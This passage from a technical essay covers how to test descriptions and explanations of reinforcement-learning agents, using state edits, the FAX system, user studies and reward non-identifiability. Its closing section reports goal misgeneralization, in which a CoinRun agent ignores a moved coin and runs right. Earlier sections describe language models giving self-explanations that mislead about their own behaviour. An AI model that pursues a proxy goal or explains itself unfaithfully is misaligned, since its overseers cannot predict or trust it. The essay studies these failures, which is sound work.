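| Sometimes turns back when conditions are unfavourable | 0% | undefined | 0% |

The first two descriptions match the policy on the same share of steps. But the first is false when the battery is low, while the second doesn't cover that case. A single combined score would not show this difference.

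Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) drew a similar distinction in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* for language models that explain their own answers. They generated questions related to each explanation and asked people to infer from it what the model would answer. *Precision* is the share of questions on which the model gave the inferred answer, excluding questions for which the explanation implies no answer. *Generality* measures how varied the remaining questions are, as 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of them.

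In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't often eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. The explanation was reasonable as a claim about Morocco, but it misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

Precision was only about 80% on yes-or-no questions, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. But it could detect bad explanations. It fell from 83% to 38% when Chen and colleagues made a model justify an answer it had rejected.

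### Running the description as a policy

Step-by-step prediction always starts from a state that the agent reached, so it doesn't show where a mistake in the description would lead. To find out, we use the description to choose every action in a run. Rules convert directly into a program, as in the earlier section on rules. For prose, a language model can write the program. When a user wants to compare a learned policy with another strategy, such as a simple on-off controller, *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to turn the user's words into code, then simulates the result. The same step would work for testing a description.

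The description that is wrong only in cell 3 with a low battery matches the policy on 94.6% of steps, but following it changes the outcome of about one run in six. It delivers in 80% of runs instead of 64%, because every run that reaches that state now ends in a delivery.

Whoever writes the program must take care not to add to the description. "The robot turns back when its battery is low" doesn't give an action for a high battery, and a programmer who knows the task will naturally fill in "right". The description would then get credit for something it doesn't contain. It is safer to mark such gaps and report how often the program relied on a filled-in action. We should also compare which states the program and the policy visit and how their runs end, because different behaviour can earn the same reward.

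### Editing a state

None of these checks can separate two features that always change together. Suppose the corridor robot has a warning light that comes on whenever its battery is low. "It turns back when the light is on" and "it turns back when the battery is low" imply the same action in every recorded state, and following either description produces the same runs. To find out which is right, we switch on the light in the simulator while the battery is high and see whether the robot turns back.

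An edit can test a claim only if the claim implies a result. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed explanations based on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a game's screen that most affect an agent's network. They found 46 claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with more direct experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. It is unclear what experiment could show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating which objects matter, what the agent has learned about them and what behaviour should result.

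They then tested a popular claim about Breakout, that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. If the claim were true, the highlighting around the tunnel should have stayed much the same when they moved the bricks sideways with the tunnel intact, but it changed. They measured the highlighting, not the agent's moves, so the result weakens the evidence for aiming but doesn't rule aiming out.

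Their test on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, did measure behaviour. They changed the score shown on the screen, which a sensible player could ignore. The agent then earned less reward, typically because it died early. Its play therefore depended on the displayed score, which few observers would have thought to include in a description.

Atrey and colleagues also warn about edits that change more than intended. Moving the corridor robot from cell 3 to cell 2 brings it closer to home and further from the goal. If its action changed, we could not tell which distance mattered. Adding cells at the far end of the corridor would change only the distance to the goal.

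Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, search through the possible edits systematically. They define the distance between two states as

$$d(s,s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}\{x_j \neq x'_j\},$$

where $N$ is the set of numerical features and $C$ the set of features with unordered values, such as colours. The algorithm changes one feature by one step, looks up the policy's action, and continues outwards from every state in which the action is the same. It returns the connected region of states that share the action, and the smallest edits that change it.

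For cell 3 with a low battery, the region consists of that state and cell 2 with a low battery. Charging the battery is the smallest edit that changes the action.

Elashkin and Grumberg tried the search on a taxi game. A trained agent's decision to pick up a passenger held in just three states, which differed only in the destination. This is reassuring because the destination shouldn't matter until the passenger is on board. In a small grid world, an agent's decision to move forward held in just two states, and shifting the agent by one cell made it turn. The description "the agent heads for the goal" would predict its behaviour poorly there, even if it fitted the recorded runs.

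The method requires a policy that always takes the same action in the same state, and features that change in steps. Some of the edited states may be impossible to reach in practice, such as one where the warning light is on while the battery is full. The policy's action in such a state helps show what the policy responds to, but not what the robot will do in use.

If the behaviour is random, we need to repeat each test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, edited the prompts of language models and sampled 30 responses to each version. One model misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it did so in one of 30. They counted an edit as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if it moved by at most 15.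 They did not use the cases in between.

### FAX: testing a draft claim by claim

A description can score well overall and still contain false claims, so someone has to test each claim individually. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between how often GPT-4's explanations contained invented facts and how well GPT-4 predicted an agent's next action from them.

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, built a system called FAX to do this. A language model receives a question about an agent's decision, gathers information with four tools and drafts an answer. One tool, SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributed to the decision, and another picks out important moments with HIGHLIGHTS. FAX treats the output of both as possibly wrong. The other two edit a state, or search for edits that change the action, and they report only what the policy did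 when they ran it. FAX then checks the draft in four steps:

1. Split the draft into claims that are small enough to test.
2. Mark the source of each claim: a run of the policy, one of the less reliable tools, or the language model's general knowledge. Claims from the last two sources need a test, as do claims that conflict with the observed state.
3. Plan up to three tests per claim, preferably ones that could prove it wrong.
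4. Edit the state, run the policy, and mark the claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.

The final answer keeps the corroborated claims and drops or rewrites the refuted ones. It leaves out inconclusive claims or words them cautiously. Suppose a draft about the corridor robot reads "It turned back to recharge, because its battery was low and it was far from home."

| Claim | Likely source | Test in cell 3, low battery | Policy's action | Decision |
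|---|---|---|---|---|
| It turned back because its battery was low | SHAP | Charge the battery | right | keep |
| It turned back because it was far from home | general knowledge | Move it to cell 2 | left, as before | drop |
| It was going to recharge | general knowledge | none, as there is no charger | – | drop or hedge |

### The Crafter benchmark

Kim and colleagues tested FAX on Crafter, a survival game in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and sleeps. They trained three agents with different rewards. Diamond Seeker earned extra reward for achievements related to diamonds, Item Hoarder earned extra reward for a larger inventory, and Pacifist lost reward for attacking monsters. Two of these agents may take the same action in the same state for different reasons, so general knowledge of the game isn't enough to explain an agent's choice.

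Each of the 41 scenarios combines an agent, a state and a question. Ten questions are about why the agent did something, 11 about what it would do if something changed, ten about when it would take some action, and ten about its plans. Examples include "Why does the model not run away from monsters?" and "When will the model sleep?"

To score an explanation, a language model turns it into five tests. Each test has a claim, an edit to the state, and the action the explanation implies the agent will take after the edit. A program makes the edit and runs the agent, and the score is the share of tests in which the agent takes the implied action. Each method gave three answers per scenario, for a total of 615 tests per method.

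| Method | Why | What if | When | Plan | All tests | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw output of the tools | 31% | 19% | 14% | 14% | 20% | 0.26 |
| Language model without tools | 13% | 17% | 11% | 17% | 14% | 0.99 |
| Language model with free use of tools | 8% | 34% | 12% | 17% | 18% | 0.99 |
| FAX without the checks | 13% | 28% | 11% | 15% | 17% | 0.99 |
| FAX with reflection instead of checks | 11% | 30% | 19% | 11% | 18% | 0.96 |
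| FAX | 54% | 48% | 35% | 48% | 46% | 0.97 |

Predictions from FAX explanations came true in 46% of tests, against 20% for the best alternative, the unedited output of the tools. Explanations from language models that did not test or reconsider their claims scored between 14% and 18%, although they scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency on another automatic rating. Crafter has 17 actions, so blind guessing would be right about 6% of the time.

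FAX's improvement over its drafts came from running the policy rather than from rewriting them. Kim and colleagues had the language model reflect on the same drafts and decide which parts to keep, revise or remove, without running any tests. The drafts scored 18% both before and after this reflection, while FAX's final answers scored 40% and beat the reflected versions in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

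FAX's final answers were the same ones that had scored 46% before, but the language model wrote new tests for them, so a difference of a few points on this benchmark means little. When a smaller language model wrote the tests, FAX scored 28% and the next best method scored 17%.

A more serious limit is that each explanation gets its own tests. A cautious explanation that lists a few simple facts may face easier tests than one that describes a whole strategy. FAX may benefit especially, because its answers can include the results of edits it has already tried, and the test writer may reuse them as tests. In a separate experiment on tables of data, Kim and colleagues gave such repeats only 30% of the usual weight, but they describe no such correction for Crafter. They suggest adding the same fixed set of test states for every explanation. Another limit is that they did not ask people to make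 predictions.

The checks also increase token use. FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question with them and 14,900 without. Even with the checks, more than half of its predictions were wrong. Testing removes false claims, but the remaining claims may hold only near the states where FAX tested them.

### Predicting with and without the explanation

The Crafter score applies a general principle that Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, state directly: a faithful explanation should help an observer predict behaviour on related inputs. To measure the help, the observer has to predict twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses this design, as do Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, with both people and language models as observers. Mayne and colleagues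 divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct predictions. Someone who knows nothing about the corridor robot except its goal would probably guess "right" every time and be correct on 82.4% of steps. "The robot always goes right" leaves that figure unchanged, so its gain is 0. "The robot turns back when its battery is low" raises it to 100%, a gain of 1.

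Mayne and colleagues applied the test to 18 language models that explained their own answers. In one task, a model read a short patient profile, decided whether the patient had heart disease, and gave its reasons. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a real patient whose profile differed in at most two features. Across seven datasets and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from every model improved the predictions, with gains of 11% to 37% depending on the model. By dataset, the average gain ranged from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diagnosing diabetes.

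Most of this improvement did not depend on a model having special knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, the gains fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. This is encouraging for descriptions by outside observers, but it also means that an explanation can pass the test without reflecting how the model reached its answer.

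A good average can also hide bad cases. For 6% to 15% of predictions, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose not to swerve, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve.

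The result also depends on the predictor. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models often solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. The language models predicted the output of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong in half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Without explanations or examples, the language models scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifiers.

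Explanations added little to this. In a task about people's professions, one explanation linked "dentist" to teeth and dentistry. In another, professors and PhDs were evidence against "dentist", but both explanations led to the same average score.

Hiding the category names created a new problem, because the best explanation was then one that only revealed which name belonged to which label and didn't describe how the classifier worked. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation for comparison and testing more of the cases where the model makes mistakes. For an agent, the equivalent is to test many states in which it does something unexpected.

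Detailed information about a model may not improve predictions of its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues gave a language model the transcript of a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change another model's behaviour. The predictions were no more or less accurate when the language model had access to three tools that interpret the other model's internal activity. The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. One tool's output contained an explicit cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit changed the behaviour. A description is easier to use and test if it includes what would make the agent act differently.

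### A checklist for reviewers

1. Recalculate every number from the log, and check words such as "usually" and "never" in the same way.
2. Predict the actions in whole runs that nobody used to write the description. Compare the result with always guessing the most common action.
3. Calculate recall for each action and list the mismatches by state. Read those with the highest stakes first.
4. Report coverage next to fidelity, and mark every sentence that implies no action.
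5. Run the description as a policy, count how often the program had to fill a gap, and compare how the runs end.
6. For every "because", change that feature alone and run the policy. Also try changes that should make no difference.
7. Test competing descriptions on the same states, including some in which the agent does something unexpected.
8. Delete the claims that fail, and label the ones that nobody could test.

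## Testing whether people understand the agent better

A description can pass every check on that list and still not help anyone, because people may misread it or stop reading halfway through. Researchers test whether it helps by giving people the description and setting them a task, and the choice of task determines what the result can show.

| Task | What a good score shows | How it can mislead |
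|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | People can apply the description to a particular state | Guessing the most common action may score well |
| Match a description to an agent | People can tell this agent from the others on offer | The task is easy if the agents look very different |
| Find a fault | People notice unwanted behaviour | Reporting a fault every time scores well if every agent has one |
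| Choose the better agent | People can judge overall quality | They may not know when or why either agent fails |
| Rate satisfaction | People like the explanation | They can like something they have misunderstood |

Suppose we show people two videos, one of the corridor robot and one of a robot that always moves right, and ask which matches the corridor robot's description. In the 64% of runs where the battery survives the first two moves, both robots drive straight to cell 4. If both videos show such runs, even someone who understood the description perfectly would have to guess. Choosing the better robot would be easier, since the one that always moves right delivers every load, but people could choose correctly without knowing when the corridor robot turns back.

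### Why ratings are weak evidence

The easiest test is to ask people how clear or useful they found an explanation. Gyevnar and Towers object that this measures only opinions, not whether the explanation works in practice. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared people's ratings of explanations with how well they identified an agent's goal. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw game situations with explanations and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

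| Explanation | Correct goal |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% |
| Text and chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence stating its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map of what influences its next action | 22.5% |

Participants also rated how easy it was to identify the goals and how well they understood each explanation. Neither rating correlated with accuracy.

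The accuracy figures can overstate how well people understood the agents. People who saw the expected rewards were right 50.5% of the time about the agent that tried to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time about the others. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign. People who saw the sentence about the next action recognised the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, largely because "survive" was their most common answer. They chose it 144 times out of 400, although it was correct only 100 times.

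Zhang and colleagues found a similar mismatch between ratings and performance when they tested their decision-tree method on people. Participants judged GPT-4's explanations about equally helpful whether it had written them from a path through the tree or from raw state-action pairs, but they predicted the agent's next move far better with the explanations from the path. In interviews, some admitted that an explanation from raw pairs didn't fit the agent's strategy, but they accepted it because it could have been true of some other agent.

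People may also give high ratings to explanations that agree with their beliefs. In a pilot for *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, participants often rated a practice question as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Similarly, someone who assumes the corridor robot goes home to recharge might give a high rating to a false sentence about recharging. Ratings are still worth collecting, because people may not read an explanation they dislike.

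### Designing a fair test

A fair prediction test needs a group that gets no explanation, because always answering "right" would score 82.4% on questions drawn from the corridor robot's recordings. Asking about high and low battery levels equally often lowers that score to 50%.

The questions should also cover situations people haven't seen. If a clip shows the robot turning back in cell 3, a question about cell 3 tests memory, while a question about cell 2 with a low battery tests whether the viewer has connected the turn with the battery. The test should include several agents and, as in tests with language models, at least one that does something unexpected. If the same people try two formats, the order should vary and each format should describe a different agent. Otherwise they will remember the first description when they see the second.

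The study also needs enough people. If 50% of people answer a question correctly without an explanation and 70% do with one, we would need about 90 people per group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For an improvement from 50% to 60%, we would need nearly 400 per group. Asking each person several questions reduces these numbers, but not in proportion, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Many studies of agent explanations are much smaller than this, so "no significant difference" may only mean that the study was too small to detect one.

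### What helps people predict an agent

In Zhang and colleagues' study, 29 people, mostly students, watched an agent in the search-and-rescue game and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation and predicted again. Some explanations came from GPT-4, which was given either the path or raw pairs, some from a template that listed the tests on the path, and some from a human expert.

According to the paper's main text, GPT-4's explanations from the path made the odds of a correct prediction about four times as high as with no explanation. If half the predictions were right without an explanation, 80% would be right with one. But the appendix gives the fourfold increase for the comparison with the template, and an increase of about 14 times for the comparison with no explanation. The appendix is probably right, because the comparison with no explanation has the most data, so we would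 expect it to have the smallest standard error, and in the appendix it does. The improvement was statistically significant either way.

Some of the improvement may come from having a second try, since people always predicted first without an explanation. That can't be the whole reason, because people also had a second try after reading the explanations from raw pairs, and those explanations led to much worse predictions.

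People clearly preferred the human expert's explanations to those GPT-4 generated from the path, but the accuracy of their predictions did not differ significantly between the two. The accuracy comparison depended on only 16 cases, those in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other to a wrong one. The reported p-value of 0.455 corresponds to a split of 10 to 6, and a significant result would have required at least 13 to 3. GPT-4 may well match the expert on accuracy, but the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

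Diagrams may also help. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, drew graphs with an arrow wherever one quantity in a game, such as the number of barracks, seemed to affect another, such as the number of soldiers. Eight experienced strategy game players predicted what would happen next in a simple strategy game, once with a graph of the current situation and once with earlier states and a score for each feature's influence. All eight answered correctly with the graph, and four did without it.

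The three researchers call this evidence exploratory, and it is weak. The totals suggest that each person gave one answer in each condition, so only the four people who got one right and one wrong provide evidence of a difference between the conditions. By chance alone, all four would do better in the same condition one time in eight. One question was also which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and people could almost read the answer off the graph.

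The players rated the graphs of single situations 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents and 4.38 for containing enough information. A graph of the whole strategy, which did not show how strong each effect was, scored 4.50 and 3.75 on the same two measures. One player was puzzled by two types of unit that each seemed to reduce the other, until the experimenter explained that the agent was trading one off against the other. A graph may therefore need a sentence or two of explanation.

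Another approach is to have people correct mistakes, as mathematics teachers sometimes ask students to do. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, 39 people learned the behaviour of two simulated robots from demonstrations and practice questions. For practice, 14 people predicted the robot's route, and 13 predicted it and explained their reasoning. The other 12 saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common mistakes from an earlier study. Everyone then predicted routes in new environments, and 30 people returned for another test 24 to 36 hours later.

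None of the study's six hypotheses was supported. The groups did not differ significantly on either test, in how much work the learning seemed to take, or in how much people thought they had learned. Their changes between the two tests did not differ significantly either (p = 0.59 for the number of correct routes), though the abstract suggests that explaining and correcting improve memory over time because the two groups that did so improved slightly while the other got slightly worse. With 8 to 12 people per group in the second test, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

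The study also measured how much less reward a predicted route would earn than the robot's own route, which gives partial credit to people who are nearly right. Of the 25 people who had to explain their answers, 15 reasoned mainly about rewards and costs, and they generally predicted the robots better than those who copied earlier examples or restated the task. Lage and colleagues saw the same pattern on their grid of coloured tiles. A description of an agent may therefore be more useful if it includes the agent's trade-offs, such as how long a detour the robot will make to avoid mud.

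### What helps people find a fault

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) reports an early study with a proper comparison group. The study recruited 124 people at a university who had never taken an AI course. At each of 14 decisions in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw only the game. The other three also saw saliency maps, bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected from each action, or both.

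At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. Only the group with both aids scored significantly higher than the group without explanations. The accuracy of participants' predictions varied greatly from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving with practice.

The agent had a fault that the researchers called paranoia. It predicted large penalties for harming its own side, even when it was attacking an enemy. Only eight people noticed, and all of them had seen the reward bars. The wrong predictions hardly showed in the agent's behaviour, since it seemed to attack its own side only when it had no other option. People who saw only the game had little chance of finding the fault, and a description based on recorded actions would probably miss it too.

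Saliency maps seemed to help people notice that the agent behaved differently near the end. When it was about to die, it tended to launch suicidal attacks. Of the 15 people who mentioned the change, ten had seen the maps.

### Why people preferred text in one study and pictures in another

Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM's written summaries on 192 people without specialist knowledge. Each person watched a two-minute video of an agent, then saw a written summary and a set of HIGHLIGHTS clips. The written summary got higher ratings on every question, and 75.5% of participants thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour.

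Participants then had to match a summary to one of three short videos. About half of them saw text summaries and the others saw clips. Each participant answered three questions, one each for the goal-directed, random and short-sighted agents, and accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups on any of them. Both groups did better than guessing.

This does not establish that the formats work equally well. With about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. The groups also weren't fully separate, because everyone had already seen both kinds of summary for one of the agents. People with clips could match one video to another by appearance, while people with text had to work out what the described behaviour would look like. The study had no group without a summary, because people in such a group would have had nothing to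 match.

Mishra and colleagues found the opposite preference. Ten computer science students who were not experts in reinforcement learning asked "why", "why not" and "when" questions in PolicyExplainer, a visual interface, and in a text interface that used Hayes and Shah's method. All ten preferred the visual answers. The lowest rating of the visual answers for ease of understanding was higher than the highest rating of the text. People took an average of 40 seconds on a "why" answer with the visual interface and 98 seconds with the text, and some gave up on the text.

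Of the three domains in the evaluation, only the taxi game, which has 500 states, was used to compare the visual interface with text. The students used only the visual interface to explore the other two, a box-carrying robot and an agent that recommends HIV drugs. Three HIV researchers also tried both interfaces and found PolicyExplainer easier to understand, although one wanted more annotations for people without a technical background. Participants didn't have to predict any actions, and the timer stopped when they thought they understood, so the study measured how easy the explanations felt rather than whether people understood them correctly.

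The two studies used very different kinds of text. SySLLM's summaries are short, but the text interface in the PolicyExplainer study listed every condition under which the agent would take an action, in long, tangled sentences. PolicyExplainer's visual answers were more selective. In both studies, people preferred the format that summarised more. Some of SySLLM's readers said they preferred its summaries because the clips left them to work out the pattern themselves.

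The questions also differed, since SySLLM's readers wanted an overview of an agent and PolicyExplainer's users mostly asked about particular actions. A fairer comparison would keep the content the same. For the corridor robot, we could give one group the sentence "It goes right when its battery is high and left when it is low" and another group the heatmap with a strip for each battery level.

### Whether text makes people too trusting

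People over-rely on an explanation if they follow it even when it is wrong. Fluent text seems likely to encourage this, and there are some signs that it does.

Zhang and colleagues warned participants that explanations might contain errors and asked them to mark any they found. Their marks weren't significantly related to whether an explanation contained a fact GPT-4 had invented. The researchers conclude that people can't reliably detect invented facts, but the estimate is too uncertain to show this. The odds of marking an explanation with an invented fact could have been anywhere from a quarter to ten times the odds of marking one without. Invented facts also didn't significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions.

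Two studies also compared people's confidence with their accuracy. When Admoni and colleagues asked people to identify the short-sighted agent, people who read text were significantly more confident than those who watched clips, but not significantly more accurate. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, people who watched videos were right more often when they felt more confident. When people were given the sentence about the next action, their accuracy fell as their confidence rose.

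Some of SySLLM's readers also believed they had learned from the text why the agent acted as it did. One had seen an agent turn at apparently random corners and wrote that "the summary explains why". But the language model received only captions and rewards, so any reason it gave was an inference. Another reader claimed to have identified "code that the agent is using", including a rule to turn right at walls. Nobody wrote such a rule, and the summary only described a pattern in the agent's behaviour. Someone who mistakes a pattern for a programmed rule may expect it to hold in untested situations.

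None of these studies measured over-reliance directly. A study could do so by adding a false sentence to a description and asking about a state where that sentence gives the wrong answer. For the corridor robot, the sentence could be "It turns back in cell 3 even when its battery is high". Most people without a description would probably guess correctly that the robot carries on to cell 4. The increase in "left" answers among people who had read the false sentence would show how far it had misled them. Showing some of them a clip of the robot carrying on would test whether they trust the sentence over what they can see.

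### Which format suits which task

The best evidence on predicting a single action supports a short text that names the conditions behind that action, although this evidence comes from only 29 people. Videos of an agent's behaviour were by far the best for working out its goal. But the texts in that comparison covered only the next action or the expected rewards, and a summary of the whole policy might have done better. Reward bars help people find faults in the agent's estimates, but they require access to those estimates.

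Most people prefer a short summary to a set of clips for an overview of an agent, but there is no good evidence that either leads to better understanding. An interactive display is a reasonable choice for someone with many questions about particular states, if they have time to learn it.

Speech is a safer choice than text for anything urgent, because people who are busy working with an agent may not notice text. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compared written and spoken explanations among 24 participants playing a fast-paced game alongside an agent. The two groups scored about the same (113 points with text and 116 with speech) and found the game equally demanding. But several participants in the text group didn't notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone in the speech group noticed them.

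Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each pattern that a written summary describes. Readers would get the short text they prefer and could compare it with what the agent did. The clips should include some cases where the pattern fails, because clips chosen only to illustrate a pattern will always seem to confirm it.

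## What recorded behaviour cannot show

Even if a description matches every recorded step and readers understand it perfectly, it may still mislead them about the agent. Recordings do not show what the agent would do in states it never reached, what goal, if any, it pursues, or how its network arrives at an action.

### States the agent never reached

Suppose the corridor robot can now wait as well as move, and has a camera that adds the feature "person ahead" to its state. Nobody entered the corridor during the recordings, so the feature is false at every recorded step. A policy that waits whenever a person is ahead and one that drives on therefore produce the same runs, heatmap and graph. The description "it goes right when its battery is high and left when it is low" also matches every recorded step of both policies.

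The new feature doubles the number of decision states from five to ten, but the recordings contain only five of them. In each of the other five, the robot could wait or make any move the corridor allows. It has two options in cell 1 and three in each of the other four states, so 2 × 3⁴ = 162 policies fit the recordings equally well.

The usual scores don't reveal the problem. Fidelity is 100%, and so is coverage if we count the robot's steps. Coverage would fall to 50% if we counted states instead, but only if the analyst had thought to list the feature. More recordings help if people sometimes walk into the corridor, but not if the simulator contains no people. Most readers will assume that a delivery robot stops for people, because they expect any sensible robot to do so.

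In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, on levels of 10 by 10 squares. The network couldn't accept larger levels, so they replaced its output stage with a simpler one that could. On levels made of one long zig-zag path, the modified network solved every size up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however much extra time it had. Recordings of ordinary levels would not have shown where that limit was.

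### Many goals fit the same behaviour

People often describe behaviour by its purpose, for example by saying that the robot "wants to get home". Behaviour alone does not identify that purpose, because the observed policy is optimal for a large set of different rewards. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and it is the central difficulty of inferring a goal from behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning). *Learning from humans*, The Gradient's introduction to the subject, gives the extreme case, in which the reward is zero everywhere and every policy is optimal.

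The corridor policy is optimal for each of these rewards:

| Reward | How an observer might put it |
|---|---|
| 1 for a delivery, −2 for each move right on a low battery | It wants to deliver but protects its battery |
| 1 for delivering from cell 3 on a high battery, 0.1 for getting home with a low one, −0.01 for each move | It wants to deliver or, failing that, to get home |
| −1 for each move that breaks the rule "right on high, left on low" | It wants to follow a rule |
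| 0 for everything | It wants nothing |

Adding a second home base in cell 4 would distinguish the first two rewards. In cell 3 with a low battery, a robot that maximised the first reward would still go left, while one that maximised the second would go right, to the nearer base.

The robot's designers may have used none of these rewards. If they rewarded only deliveries, turning back in cell 3 is a mistake, so an observer who assumed the robot pursued its goal well would rule out the true reward.

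Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how far behaviour narrows down the reward, given unlimited data. For an optimal agent, their result amounts to a recipe for making rewards that fit. Choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state in which the agent has to act, and zero for states where the run is over. Then set the rewards so that every action satisfies

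$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

where $S'$ is the next state, with equality for exactly those actions that are best in $s$. The same behaviour is then optimal, and $\Psi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from $s$. Since we could choose $\Psi$ freely, the agent's choices don't tell us how much it values any state.

Some of these differences are harmless. Potential shaping, for instance, turns a reward $R$ into

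$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero once the run is over. Over a whole run, the extra terms cancel except for $-\Phi$ of the starting state, which the agent can't influence. In the corridor, let $\Phi$ be the cell number and $\gamma = 1$. The robot now earns 1 extra for each step right and loses 1 for each step left, until the last move. A delivery adds 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, and a run that turns back in cell 3 adds 1 + 1 − 1 − 2 = −1. The new reward seems to pay for progress, but it favours exactly the same policies as the old one.

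Other differences between rewards may show in behaviour only when the environment changes. Suppose we add 1 to the reward whenever a high battery stays high after a move and subtract 4 whenever it runs low. In the corridor, the average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the best policy stays the same. With a battery that runs low on half of its moves, the average change is −1.5, and the original and modified rewards may favour different behaviour. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward inferred in one environment can be practically unconstrained in another when the two respond differently to the agent's actions. The proof assumes that rewards can depend on the next state, as they do here. Behaviour also provides very little information about rewards in states the agent never visited.

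Cao, Cohen and Szpruch confirm that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. But they show that, for agents trained to keep some randomness in their actions, observing behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity.

### What the CoinRun agents had learned

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem in trained agents. In CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels, the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The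 agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

Recordings from the training levels would have strongly supported the sentence "it wants to reach the coin". The agent reliably reached the coin, so an intention score like the one Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate would also have been high.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that could not see the coin. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than that agent did. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which the standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. Without the baseline, a reader might take 59% as a sign that the agent usually goes for the coin. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was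 better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also looked at the network's estimate of $V$, which their training method learns alongside the policy. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. An agent guided by that estimate should stop at the end wall. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

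| Description | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Permeable end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It wants the coin" | runs to the end | goes to the coin | depends on the coin |
| "It wants to reach the end wall" | runs to the end | runs past the coin | stops at the wall |
| "It wants to go right" | runs to the end | runs past the coin | goes through |
| What the agent did | ran to the end | usually ran past the coin | went through |

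Recordings from training would fill only the first column, which can't distinguish the three descriptions. "It wants to go right" fits all the tests, though Langosco and colleagues accept that other goals might fit them too. "It wants to reach the coin" is a prediction about levels where the coin is somewhere else. An author who hasn't tested the agent on such levels can report only that it reached the coin and that the coin was always at the right-hand end.

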